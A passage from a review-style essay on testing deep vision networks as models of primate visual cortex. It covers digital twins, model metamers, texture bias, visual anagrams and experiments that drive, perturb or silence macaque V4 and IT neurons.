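All the predicted responses in that table come from digital twins. The V4 twin consists of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which the researchers left unchanged, and weights that they fitted to each neuron. A description of a V4 neuron based on this twin therefore describes a weighted combination of ResNet-50's features. If a researcher finds the same feature in another network trained on ImageNet, the match may partly reflect similarity between the two networks rather than between a network and cortex.

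Suppose a V4 neuron responds to round, glossy shapes, but only when the surrounding texture has a property that ResNet-50 does not represent. The twin learns only the response to round, glossy shapes. The photographs it ranks highest contain eyes, so Gemini describes eyes, the image generator draws them, and the twin predicts strong responses to the generated images. A researcher then finds an eye detector in a network and reports a match with V4. All the steps agree, but none of them shows that the neuron's response also depends on the surrounding texture.

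The choice of neurons can also make agreement more likely. The researchers kept only neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses. In V4, 52 percent of the neurons passed. A neuron that responds to something ResNet-50 doesn't represent would tend to fail, so the neurons most unlike the network are the most likely to be missing from the results. For a neuron that just passes, the twin accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in its average responses.

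Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs, the twin, Gemini and the image generator share much of the same training material, and that this may inflate the apparent success. The random photographs go through the same twin and do much worse, so shared training material can't explain the whole result. But this control doesn't test whether the descriptions hold for images unlike those in ImageNet. Ren and Bashivan's maps to macaque V4 did much worse on synthetic patterns than on natural images, so the descriptions may not hold for such images either.

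The studies in this section differ in how far they checked the twin against the animal:

| Study | Animal and area | Check on recorded neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | mouse V1 | the same neurons responded to the new images |
| *A Tale of Two Tails* | macaque V4 | neurons responded to images made to suppress them |
| *Dual-feature selectivity* | macaque V1 and V4 | responses to 75 or 150 test images |
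| Lad and colleagues | macaque V1 and V4 | none for the descriptions |

In the macaque experiments of *Dual-feature selectivity*, the researchers used the twin to pick the test images that should produce each neuron's highest and lowest responses, then checked the picks against the recorded responses. For neurons with graded responses, both picks were usually right, and the response to the image picked as lowest was below baseline. For the other neurons, the picks for the lowest response were hardly better than chance. This test uses real responses, but only to a small set of images, not to the million photographs on which the descriptions are based.

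The researchers also checked their V4 images with a second twin that had a different design and no training on ImageNet categories. Its predictions matched the first twin's on which images were extreme, which makes it less likely that the features come from ResNet-50 alone. But both twins were trained on the same recordings, so they could share errors wherever those recordings give little information.

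Some studies rely on the twin for the whole experiment. *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a twin fitted to calcium imaging from three macaques to study how several known properties of V4 are related. Parts of the model V4 that responded more to outlined shapes than to textures also tended to respond more to solid objects than to flat ones. Physiologists had measured these preferences in separate experiments, so the proposed link is new, and it is easy to obtain from a twin. It remains a prediction about V4 until someone records neurons' responses to both sets of images.

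Recording from the neurons avoids this circularity because their responses don't depend on the network that proposed the images. If the twin is wrong about the eye-like neuron, that neuron will respond strongly to some pictures of eyes and weakly to others when the surroundings vary, revealing the error. To test the descriptions by Lad and colleagues, researchers would show the monkeys the generated pictures and others that fit each description but vary in everything it leaves out.

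Such a test can still miss features if researchers use a network to choose all the images. In mice, Ding and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their image search with a twin of a different design, and found similar images for each neuron. Researchers could also include images chosen without a twin, such as drawings, scientific pictures and artificial patterns, and check whether any drive the neuron more strongly than the images that fit its description.

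## Which image changes models and cortex ignore

A dog still looks like a dog when it turns its head or walks into the shade. A system is invariant to a change in an image if the change doesn't alter its response. If a network and the cortex respond to the same features, as premise 2 requires, they should be invariant to the same changes. Researchers can test this without first deciding what any unit or neuron responds to.

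Ordinary photographs are a poor test because shape, texture and category vary together in them. An elephant's outline nearly always comes with an elephant's skin. Let $s$ measure how elephant-like an outline is and $t$ how elephant-like a surface is. If a neuron responds only to $s$, a model unit responds only to $t$, and the two correlate at 0.9 across photographs, the unit will predict the neuron with a correlation of 0.9. Testing on more photographs, even held-out ones, won't reveal the mismatch, since $s$ and $t$ are just as correlated in them. In a set with equal numbers of elephant and cat outlines, half of each drawn with the other animal's surface, the correlation between unit and neuron would fall to zero.

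### Images that a network treats as the same

A model metamer is an image built to produce nearly the same activations in a model as another image. The word comes from research on human perception, including color vision, where physically different lights can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to find what networks ignore without guessing it in advance.

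They chose a photograph and a layer, and recorded the layer's activations $A$. Then, as in feature visualization, they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image, but here to reduce

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A'$ is the layer's response to the changing image. After 24,000 steps they kept the result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of random pairs of images, and if the network gave both images the same label.

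If two images produce the same activations at one layer of a feedforward network, they also do so at every later layer. For example, if a layer only adds two pixels, the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4, so all later layers respond to them identically. Earlier layers may still respond differently. Later layers can therefore have more metamers (different images that produce the same activations) for a given photograph, and these can look less like it.

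The researchers showed people each image for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. They did not ask whether the metamer and the photograph looked the same, because people can notice differences that don't affect object recognition. If a network shares human invariances for recognition, people should recognize a dog in every metamer of a dog photograph, even if the picture looks odd.

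Metamers from the early layers of ten standard vision networks closely resembled the photographs, and people recognized them. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. When the experiments began, five of the ten networks ranked between 1st and 59th on a neural prediction benchmark, including 1st, 2nd and 4th.

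Feather and colleagues also tried several changes to the networks:

| Change | Human recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on larger datasets | still near chance at the last layers |
| Training without labels | some gains in middle layers, near chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | no improvement |
| Adversarial training | clearly better, but late layers still well below photographs |
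| Blurring before each reduction in resolution | much better in middle layers, little change at the end |

The blurring prevents fine patterns from showing up as false coarse ones when a layer reduces its resolution. It did much more to make the network's invariances more humanlike than adding a first stage modeled on primate V1 did, so copying a known part of the cortex was not the best approach.

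### What metamers add to prediction scores

Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that people recognized best were also those that other networks recognized best. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. This counts against a strong version of the idea that large-scale training leads networks to a common representation, since networks may agree on photographs and still treat very different sets of images as equivalent.

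Neural predictivity scores barely reflect these differences. For 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues took the layer that best predicted each area on Brain-Score and compared its score with how well people recognized metamers from that layer. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The two measures may still be related, because the networks' scores were close together, which makes any correlation hard to detect. But the result shows that networks with similar scores can differ a great deal in what they ignore.

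Metamers also avoid a problem with most comparisons in this field, which is that the fitted map is flexible. Any map $g$ from activations to a neuron's response, linear or not, predicts the same response to both images when $A = A'$. If the neuron responded strongly to the photograph and weakly to the metamer, no map from that layer could predict both responses. Real metamers match only approximately, so a map that greatly amplifies small differences could still predict both responses, but ordinary reweighting could not.

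Finding out which image changes the cortex ignores would require recordings, and these experiments measured human recognition instead. The cortex might contain a stage with invariances as strange as the models', which the rest of the brain compensates for. Feather and colleagues accept that a representation that fails the test could still exist in the brain, but it couldn't account for recognition by itself. Passing also shows little, since a network that copies its input unchanged would pass.

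Feather and colleagues also consider whether each person has invariances that other people don't share, in which case networks would not be unusual. Nobody can record a person's neural responses completely enough to build the metamers that would settle this. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using people's perceptual feedback, which doesn't require such recordings. Feather and colleagues' main reply is that adversarial training and blurring removed some of the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need them.

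Another possibility is that the brain keeps most of the information in an image. It could represent an object's identity and pose as separate directions in the activity of the same neurons, and read out whichever it needs. Recognition would then be invariant to pose even though no visual area was, and a model layer that discards pose would differ from the cortex while giving the same answers.

### Images built to make models disagree

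Metamers test one network at a time, but researchers can compare several using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make candidate models give different answers. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University explains the method in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. To find out which model works most like a person, researchers can use an image that one model confidently classifies as a 3 and another confidently classifies as a 7. Ordinary pictures of handwritten digits don't help, because people and models nearly always classify them correctly.

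One way to make an image that two models classify differently is to adjust its pixels to raise whichever is lower, the first model's confidence in "3" or the second model's confidence in "7". If these start at 0.95 and 0.20, the procedure raises the second until both are high. Tal Golan and Kriegeskorte's group made images for every pair of models and every pair of digits, then asked people what they saw.

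Purely discriminative models, which use the features that separate one digit from another, could not explain people's answers. Models with a generative component did better. They represent what each digit can look like and identify which digit could have produced the image. Feather and colleagues independently suggest that generative models might have more recognizable metamers, though they note that nobody could yet build such models with human-level recognition at scale.

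People sometimes see neither digit, and then both models are wrong. Kriegeskorte says his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong in this way. The method can therefore rank models without finding a correct one. Its results for digits also may not hold for photographs of objects. Its advantage over a benchmark of photographs is that two models cannot both be right about an image on which they disagree.

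### The case against benchmarks, and the replies

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made the broadest case for experiments of this kind in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They begin with the usual evidence for networks as models of human vision, which is that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict human errors and brain responses. Their argument against this evidence has four steps.

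1. The benchmarks behind this evidence use collections of images in which nobody varied one property at a time to test a hypothesis. The scores are correlations, and they don't reveal which properties produced the predictions.
2. Because properties vary together in these collections, a network can predict people or neurons well while relying on properties that biological vision uses little or not at all.
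3. Psychologists have run many experiments that do vary one property at a time. Networks account for almost none of the results.
4. Researchers should therefore judge models by whether they explain controlled experiments, and stop competing for the best predictions.

The journal published replies alongside the article. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that the critics had no better model and that building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field. They proposed adding more comparisons with human vision to Brain-Score. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so research progresses when some networks fail. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos thought both the enthusiasm and the pessimism were excessive, since networks change quickly and a good model should both predict and explain. Linsley and Serre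 largely agreed with the critics, adding that the problem was getting worse as networks became more accurate, and they proposed changes to training.

None of these replies undermines the first two steps, which matter most for checking a model's internals. The elephant example and Malhotra and Bowers' later experiment with swapped backgrounds in macaque IT both illustrate these steps. The third step is easier to challenge because it describes the networks of its time. It also concerns people's perception rather than IT alone. A layer could match IT closely and still fail a psychological experiment if IT fails it too, and there is evidence that this happens with texture.

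### Texture in the cortex

In this research, texture means which local features an image contains and how they occur together, regardless of where they are. A common way to capture it is the Gram matrix of a network layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

Here $F_{im}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $m$. If one feature has strengths (1, 0, 2) at three positions and another has (1, 1, 0), their entry in the Gram matrix is $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$. Shuffling the positions reorders both lists in the same way, so the entry is still 1. A picture of a face and a jumbled picture with the same features can therefore have almost the same Gram matrices.

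Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, asked whether people's category-selective regions distinguish an object from scrambled images with similar complex features. People easily picked out the real object. Simulated observers that had only the fMRI responses of those regions could not, and neither could observers based on ImageNet networks or on a model of macaque IT. The same simulated observers could predict how people performed when sorting images into categories, so noise was not the reason they failed. The cortical responses still contained some information about arrangement, because a readout fitted to the particular image made them more selective for the natural arrangement.

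Direct recordings from macaques also show a bias toward texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports IT responses to objects whose shape, texture and pose the researchers varied independently. The neurons were tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to read out. The researchers then used the responses to choose which of two images better matched a sample, when one shared its shape and the other its texture. The choices consistently favored texture, about as much as the networks' choices did. People rely more on shape, so the study suggests that the shape selectivity of perception comes from later processing, perhaps beyond IT.

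If networks and cortex share texture-like features, these features might largely explain why networks predict brain responses well. *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with EEG recordings from 57 people. The study used 200 photographs, a version of each that kept only its texture, and a version that kept only the object. Network features computed from the texture versions predicted people's responses to the original photographs almost as well as features computed from the photographs themselves. This held for convolutional networks and a vision transformer. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human visual processing. This conclusion would help explain why more accurate networks often fail to predict the brain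 better, since gains in accuracy that come from something other than texture would hardly affect those predictions.

Two things weaken the inference from the EEG result. Electrodes on the scalp combine signals from large parts of the visual cortex, including early areas where nobody expects whole objects to matter. Texture can also reveal category, although Loke and colleagues describe the texture images as free of semantic information. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people distinguished some categories at above-chance rates from even the simplest texture images. A network that predicts brain responses from textures may therefore be using some information about the object's category.

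### Evidence that the cortex responds to more than texture

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* provides contrary evidence. The researchers used the responses of neurons along the macaque ventral stream to guide two image generators. DeePSim tended to produce texture-like images, and BigGAN tended to produce more object-like ones. The balance shifted gradually toward BigGAN at later stages. The generators also differ in design and training, and the researchers did not establish which difference mattered.

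This result is compatible with a texture bias in IT, because it shows which images drive neurons most, while the texture bias concerns which images evoke similar responses. Suppose texture contributes three times as much as arrangement to a neuron's response. An intact object still drives the neuron more strongly than a scrambled one, so a search for the best image will end with an object. But two images with the same texture and different arrangements will evoke more similar responses than two with the same arrangement and different textures.

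Human category-selective regions may also respond to something between texture and category. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that were each fitted to the responses of a single region. When the researchers removed a region's preferred category from the training images, most of the networks still preferred that category. This suggests that the regions respond to general structure that faces, for example, share with other images. But the face region's network could be used to tell individual faces apart, and the body region's network to distinguish poses, so the structure includes more than a crude texture. These findings are about the fitted networks, and the neurons may not behave the same way.

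Even for texture, a high prediction score doesn't guarantee a humanlike representation. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "bumpy". They computed Gram matrices from 12 convolutional networks, used an algorithm to group the pictures into 47 clusters, and measured how much a picture's cluster revealed about its human label. The best layers gave about 2.7 bits of information, compared with about 5.5 for perfect agreement.

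How well a network did on this test was not significantly correlated with its Brain-Score results (−0.10 for IT, −0.06 for V4 and −0.26 for V2). With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But all the correlations it reports are slightly negative, so they are not evidence of one.

This does not contradict the claim that networks predict the brain through texture. All 12 networks could share the texture information that predicts neurons' responses but still differ in how well their Gram matrices separate "bumpy" from "scaly". Architecture may also matter. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that three vision transformers represented textures similarly to one another but not to a convolutional network, and that they predicted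 human texture recognition better than it did.

### Recognizing objects by the arrangement of their parts

Researchers often measure a network's use of shape by showing it images such as a cat with elephant skin and counting how often it answers "cat". A network can score higher on this test by getting worse at texture, without getting better at shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that avoids this problem. Each pair of images, made with an image generator, arranges the same 16 square patches in two ways to form two different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both, so one that ignores arrangement scores zero because it gives both images the same label. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81.

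The 86 networks varied enormously, even when they were about equally good at ordinary recognition:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained with labels (ViT-B/16) | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (SigLIP) | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| BagNet-33, which sees only small patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |

The best networks, all transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text, came close to human performance. BagNet's failure rules out the possibility that networks solve the test by reading the seams where patches meet. Training on altered textures and adversarial training both made networks favor shape in the older test but barely changed their anagram scores. The scores in the table are multiples of 1/72, which suggests a small test set, so differences of a few points mean little.

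To look for the mechanism, Doshi and colleagues limited attention in one block at a time in DINOv2, a transformer that recognized 61 percent of the pairs. Performance collapsed, especially when they limited the middle blocks, if each patch could use only patches up to one or two steps away, but it hardly changed if each patch could use only patches farther away. In EVA-CLIP, another high scorer, early layers represented pictures made of the same patches similarly, while late layers represented pictures of the same kind of object similarly. ResNet-50 did not show this shift. In a follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the high-scoring networks preserve position information into their deeper layers while distant patches alter how each patch is represented.

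These results weaken the third step of Bowers and colleagues' argument, at least for this one ability. They also support the claim that a model's middle layers combine distant parts into a whole, using direct interventions on the network and no neural recordings.

### Why matching IT is not matching perception

A network layer could match macaque IT exactly, texture bias included, and feed into later layers that classify by texture. The monkey's brain could still recover shape from the same IT signals. A researcher who measured this perfect match and concluded that the network recognizes objects by shape, as people do, would be wrong about the network. De Paolis and colleagues note that earlier work on convolutional networks traced much of the texture bias to the final classification stage, because the layers before it also contain information about shape.

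The error can also go in the opposite direction. A network that recognizes anagrams about as well as people do may use its visual layers for processing that the primate brain does in areas after IT. Its late layers might then resemble IT less than a weaker network's do. This would fit Torres Diaz and Alvarez's finding that DINOv2 matched human visual regions no better than AlexNet did, though that result may depend on their images and measure.

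The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Human or animal behavior is the right check on whether a network as a whole recognizes a shape, while a claim about one layer needs recordings made with images that separate shape from texture. Anagrams would suit both, because the wolf and the elephant contain the same patches. Doshi and colleagues tested people and networks but recorded no neurons, so their results don't show whether macaque IT would respond differently to the two.

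## Testing models by driving and disturbing neurons

Recording a neuron while an animal looks at pictures shows what the neuron responds to, but not which other neurons produce that response or whether the animal uses it. Researchers can go further by using a model to design an image that should produce a chosen response, or by changing the cells' activity directly with a current, a drug or light, and making the same change in the model.

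Silencing neurons can test claims about wiring that driving them with images cannot. Suppose neurons A, B and C always fire at the same rate. In one possible circuit, A drives B and B drives C. In another, A drives B and C separately. A model with the wrong circuit can still predict all three neurons perfectly and pick the right images for driving C, because in both circuits images affect C only through A. Silencing B would distinguish the circuits, because C would stop firing only in the first.

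Predicting neurons' responses and controlling them with images both provide evidence about which features the neurons respond to. Control is the harder test because the model must work on images beyond those used to fit it. Disturbing neurons directly can also support claims about what behavior depends on, and claims about the algorithm if researchers can target the right cells.

### Images designed to control V4

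In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tried to control neural activity in macaque V4 with images. Grujičić and Illari describe and assess the experiment in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. The researchers first fitted a linear map from a convolutional network to each recording site, as in an ordinary prediction study. They then used an algorithm to synthesize images that the fitted model predicted would produce the desired response. They tried to drive a site beyond the highest activity that natural-looking images had produced, and to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The second goal is harder because an image that excites one site tends to excite others with similar preferences.

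The images drove the chosen sites in the intended way, but networks are much less reliable at predicting responses to such images. The synthetic images on which Ren and Bashivan found poor predictions of V4 came from this line of work. The drop in accuracy was smaller in one of their three monkeys, possibly because many of the synthetic images it saw covered less of the picture and evoked simpler responses. Control can succeed where prediction is poor because a model can excite a site strongly if it is right about which changes to an image raise the response, whereas a high prediction score requires it to rank all the synthetic images correctly.

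Bashivan and colleagues called control of neural activity a practical test of "understanding", putting the word in quotation marks themselves. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes the more modest argument that the model is useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". Grujičić and Illari accept that it is useful but object that the experiment links V4 only to the image and not to behavior. A researcher can control a site without knowing what it contributes to recognition. A site firing above its normal range may also be in a state that never occurs in ordinary vision.

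These objections count against using control as evidence for premise 3 (shared computation), but control is still useful for choosing between models. Two models with equal scores may yield different images for controlling the same neuron, and recordings then show which image works. Prince and colleagues (2026) report in the title of a preprint that "parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex".

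### Evolving images without a model of the neuron

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images that make neurons in macaque IT fire strongly, without fitting any model to the neurons. They used an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. After the monkey had viewed them, an algorithm kept the ten lists whose pictures had produced the highest firing rates and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the more successful lists. An experiment ran for up to 250 rounds and took one to three hours.

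Responses to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments across six monkeys. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. One site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day, than to its evolved images, which looked a little like that person.

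Feature visualization normally uses the network's weights to decide how to change the pixels. Ponce and colleagues checked that their search works without the weights. For first-layer units in a version of AlexNet, the evolved images resembled the known best images. In macaque V1, the evolved images contained the orientations that the neurons preferred in separate tests with stripes (average correlation of 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled data). Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the method more extensively in *XDream*, again using network units in place of neurons.

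The method finds images that drive neurons strongly, but their appearance depends partly on the generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* ran two searches at once, both guided by the responses of the same macaque neuron. At one site in posterior IT, the texture-like generator produced a brown curved surface and the object-like generator produced a bird on grass, and both images drove the site about equally well. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge, but a researcher who saw only the bird image might have concluded that the site detects birds.

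Across many sites, the regions of the two images that best accounted for the responses overlapped only weakly for the same site (median correlation 0.13), but more than for different sites (0.004). A search can also fail because of the generator rather than the neuron. In V1, all ten searches with the texture generator succeeded, while all ten with the object generator failed.

A neuron's apparent tuning also depends on how close the search gets to its best image. The researchers varied the object generator's final images along many directions and kept the directions that changed a neuron's response significantly. After strong searches, 52 percent of the tuning curves rose to a peak and fell again, while 12 percent only rose or only fell. After weak searches, the figures were 25 and 36 percent. A neuron can therefore seem to prefer ever more of a property because none of the images reached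 its peak. This is a reason for caution about the steadily rising tuning that Chang and Tsao reported for face cells.

For a network unit, the corresponding precaution is to repeat feature visualization with different generators or constraints and to describe only what recurs.

### Small changes that drive IT neurons

Even an image that drives a neuron very strongly need not look like anything the neuron normally prefers. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, made adversarial images for individual IT sites in a monkey. They measured a site's sensitivity as

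$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\right]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to image $x$, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of size at most $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses across ordinary images. If the standard deviation is 20 spikes per second and the largest shift that such a change can cause is 10, the sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ lets researchers compare neurons with network units, whose activations have no physical scale.

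Finding the worst change requires a model of the site. Guo and colleagues started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They used it to generate images, showed these to the monkey and refitted the model to the responses, repeating the process over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold. Random noise had a much weaker effect, which helps explain why earlier experiments had not revealed this sensitivity.

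IT sites responded even to changes of size 1, which people barely notice and which are smaller than turning one pixel from black to white. At size 10, altered pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from its most preferred category. The altered pictures usually did not look like members of the preferred category. This finding undermines labels such as "dog neuron", for network units as well as neurons. A unit and a neuron can prefer the same category of photographs but respond to different small patterns in those photographs.

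Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the 21 IT sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The real difference between the sites and those two networks could be larger, because the researchers had complete access to the networks but only an approximate model of IT.

These results do not mean that the monkey misrecognized the pictures. Each change to a picture targeted one site, and it might have little effect on a decision that draws on many sites. If primate vision as a whole is more robust than these networks, the advantage may come from how the brain combines IT responses rather than from the robustness of single neurons.

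### Training networks on IT recordings

Researchers can also use recordings to change the network. *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reviews several attempts. Making a network's first stage match known properties of V1 improved its robustness to altered images. Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained a network to match recordings from macaque IT, which made its object recognition more like that of primates and more robust to adversarial images.

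Ordinary networks are far more sensitive than IT sites, so making their units more like IT could plausibly make them more robust. But adversarial training makes units slightly less sensitive than IT sites without any neural data, so this gain in robustness does not show that the network has learned something only the brain could provide.

Controls can show whether the content of the recordings matters. Researchers could train a second network on the same recordings after shuffling the responses across images. If it improves just as much, the benefit comes from having any additional training target. They could also train a network to match an adversarially trained network instead of IT. Testing the result on monkeys whose recordings weren't used in training would show whether it depends on quirks of individual animals.

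Robustness and resemblance to cortex do not reliably go together. In Ren and Bashivan's V4 data, a robust ResNet-50 predicted responses to natural images better than the ordinary version at nearly every site. Qian and colleagues compared category decisions instead and found that adversarial training made networks' decisions less like those of ordinary networks but no more like the monkeys'. Training directly on recordings can also yield very little, as in the experiment by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf.

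Researchers disagree about whether to pursue this approach yet. Tuckute and colleagues polled ten panelists and speakers, along with 35 audience members, at a conference session in 2022. The audience was more inclined than the panelists and speakers to think that neuroscience needs more basic exploratory work before anyone collects data for building networks.

Even a very successful result would not identify the underlying circuit. This kind of training scores a layer on its responses, so any wiring that produces the right responses scores equally well.

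### Silencing and stimulating IT

Experiments that silence parts of inferior temporal (IT) cortex link it to behavior. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) proposed using the effects of silencing small parts of IT as a new constraint on models. Later work by Rajalingham and DiCarlo found that silencing different regions a few millimeters across causes different patterns of object recognition deficits.

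Most networks cannot predict such effects because their units have no location in a sheet of tissue. In topographic networks, each unit has a location, and neighboring units respond alike. The topographic network in Margalit et al. (2024) predicts both the responses and the spatial layout of several primate visual areas.

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, tested a topographic network against five results from four earlier studies. Researchers in those studies had silenced parts of monkey IT with light or with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, or had stimulated them with current. The tasks included telling male from female faces, categorizing objects and identifying faces. Schrimpf and colleagues simulated each treatment from its known effect on neurons, without fitting anything to the behavioral results. The topographic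 network reproduced the main qualitative finding in all five cases for images in the half of the visual field opposite the treated side of the brain, while a network with a random layout reproduced it in one case.

The effect of silencing neighboring units depends heavily on layout. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 units respond to faces. If they are clustered, silencing 50 neighboring units in the middle of the cluster removes half of them. If they are scattered, silencing 50 neighbors removes about five, and face recognition hardly changes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that clustering matters for these effects, but any model with a face cluster that feeds into its decisions might pass the test. It provides little evidence about how the network or the monkey computes a face response.

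Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, went from reproducing old results to planning new experiments in two macaques. They modeled the activity added by a current at distance $d$ from the electrode as

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\ r_{\max})\ e^{-d/\lambda}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline firing rate, $f$ is the pulse rate, $\gamma$ converts pulses into firing, and $\lambda$ grows with the current. The cap $r_{\max}$ is 200 spikes per second. If stimulation reaches the cap and $\lambda$ is 0.5 millimeters, the model adds 74 spikes per second at half a millimeter and 27 at one millimeter.

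The researchers matched positions on the network's sheet to the monkeys' electrodes by comparing responses to the same images. For each electrode, they made sequences of seven pictures that gradually changed the property the site was tuned to. A monkey saw one picture from a sequence and chose which end of the sequence the picture matched. The network predicted which combinations of electrode and sequence would shift the monkey's choices most when current passed through the electrode.

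| | Experiment 1 (two monkeys) | Experiment 2 (one monkey) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Average shift in the intended direction | not significant | significant (p = 0.043) |

A convincing demonstration of steering needs both results in the same experiment, which neither experiment achieved. Declining signal quality prevented further tests, including one with randomly chosen electrodes and sequences, so it is unclear how much the network's choices helped. The picture sequences also came from the monkeys' recorded responses, so some of the shift could reflect knowledge of each site's tuning that did not come from the network.

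Mehrer and colleagues also simulated stimulation of a face-selective part of the network and used an image generator to turn the altered activations into pictures. In one, a cat's tail became a second face. A patient with epilepsy reported something similar, seeing faces on top of objects when doctors stimulated a face-selective brain region. The patient's report is direct evidence that activity in this region can affect what a person sees. The simulated picture is much weaker evidence about the network, because it also depends on the generator and on the map fitted between the network and the generator.

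### Comparing mechanisms directly

A successful stimulation experiment shows that changing activity in IT and in the matching layer affects choices in a similar way. The circuits leading up to IT could still differ from the model's earlier layers, just as researchers often can't identify a known network's architecture from the usual scores. To test the circuit, researchers have to predict what happens when they disturb a step inside it.

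Sexton and Love (2022) replaced a layer's activations with recorded brain activity, translated by a linear map. If the network still classifies the object correctly, the recorded activity contains information that the rest of the network can use. According to Grujičić and Illari, activity from all areas of the ventral stream worked best when substituted into late layers. This conflicts with the usual pairing of early areas with early layers. Bashivan and colleagues relied on that pairing when they matched V4 with an intermediate stage of their network. Sexton and Love's analyses suggested that feedback from later areas carries information about object category to earlier ones.

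The swap is a more direct test of whether information is usable than a prediction score is, but it cannot show that the area and the layer perform the same function. An early area that only receives category information through feedback could pass the test when paired with a late layer. Grujičić and Illari see the conflicting pairings as a reason to think that neither study has explained object recognition. They suggest building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layer corresponds to which area, so that researchers cannot choose the pairing afterward.

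*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes working in both directions between networks and brains. Researchers can extract a mechanism from a network and look for it in the brain, or start from a known match between the two and ask which parts of the network produce it. They would use disagreements to revise both the account of the network and the hypothesis about the brain.

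In InceptionV1, high-frequency inputs excite the high-low frequency detectors from one side and inhibit them from the other. To test for the same mechanism in cortex, researchers would need to find neurons that respond like these detectors, identify the cells that send signals to them, and record what those cells respond to. They would then silence the high-frequency inputs from one side at a time. If the mechanism is the same, silencing the exciting side should weaken the neurons' response to their preferred boundary, and silencing the inhibiting side should strengthen their response to images with high frequencies on both sides.

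The mouse V1 dataset that Ding and colleagues used already combines responses with a map of connections, but it does not include such silencing. For monkeys, Tuckute and colleagues point to genetic methods that can activate or suppress selected neurons. Silencing a cell can change activity throughout a connected network, so the measurements would also have to be fast enough to separate the first signals from later feedback.

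*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* suggests using synthesized images to control activity in one area while measuring the effect on another. But an image that changes activity in V4 also changes activity in the retina and V1, so a later change in IT may not have come through V4. Repeating the experiment with V4 silenced would test whether it did.

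## Whether brain-aligned features are easier to interpret

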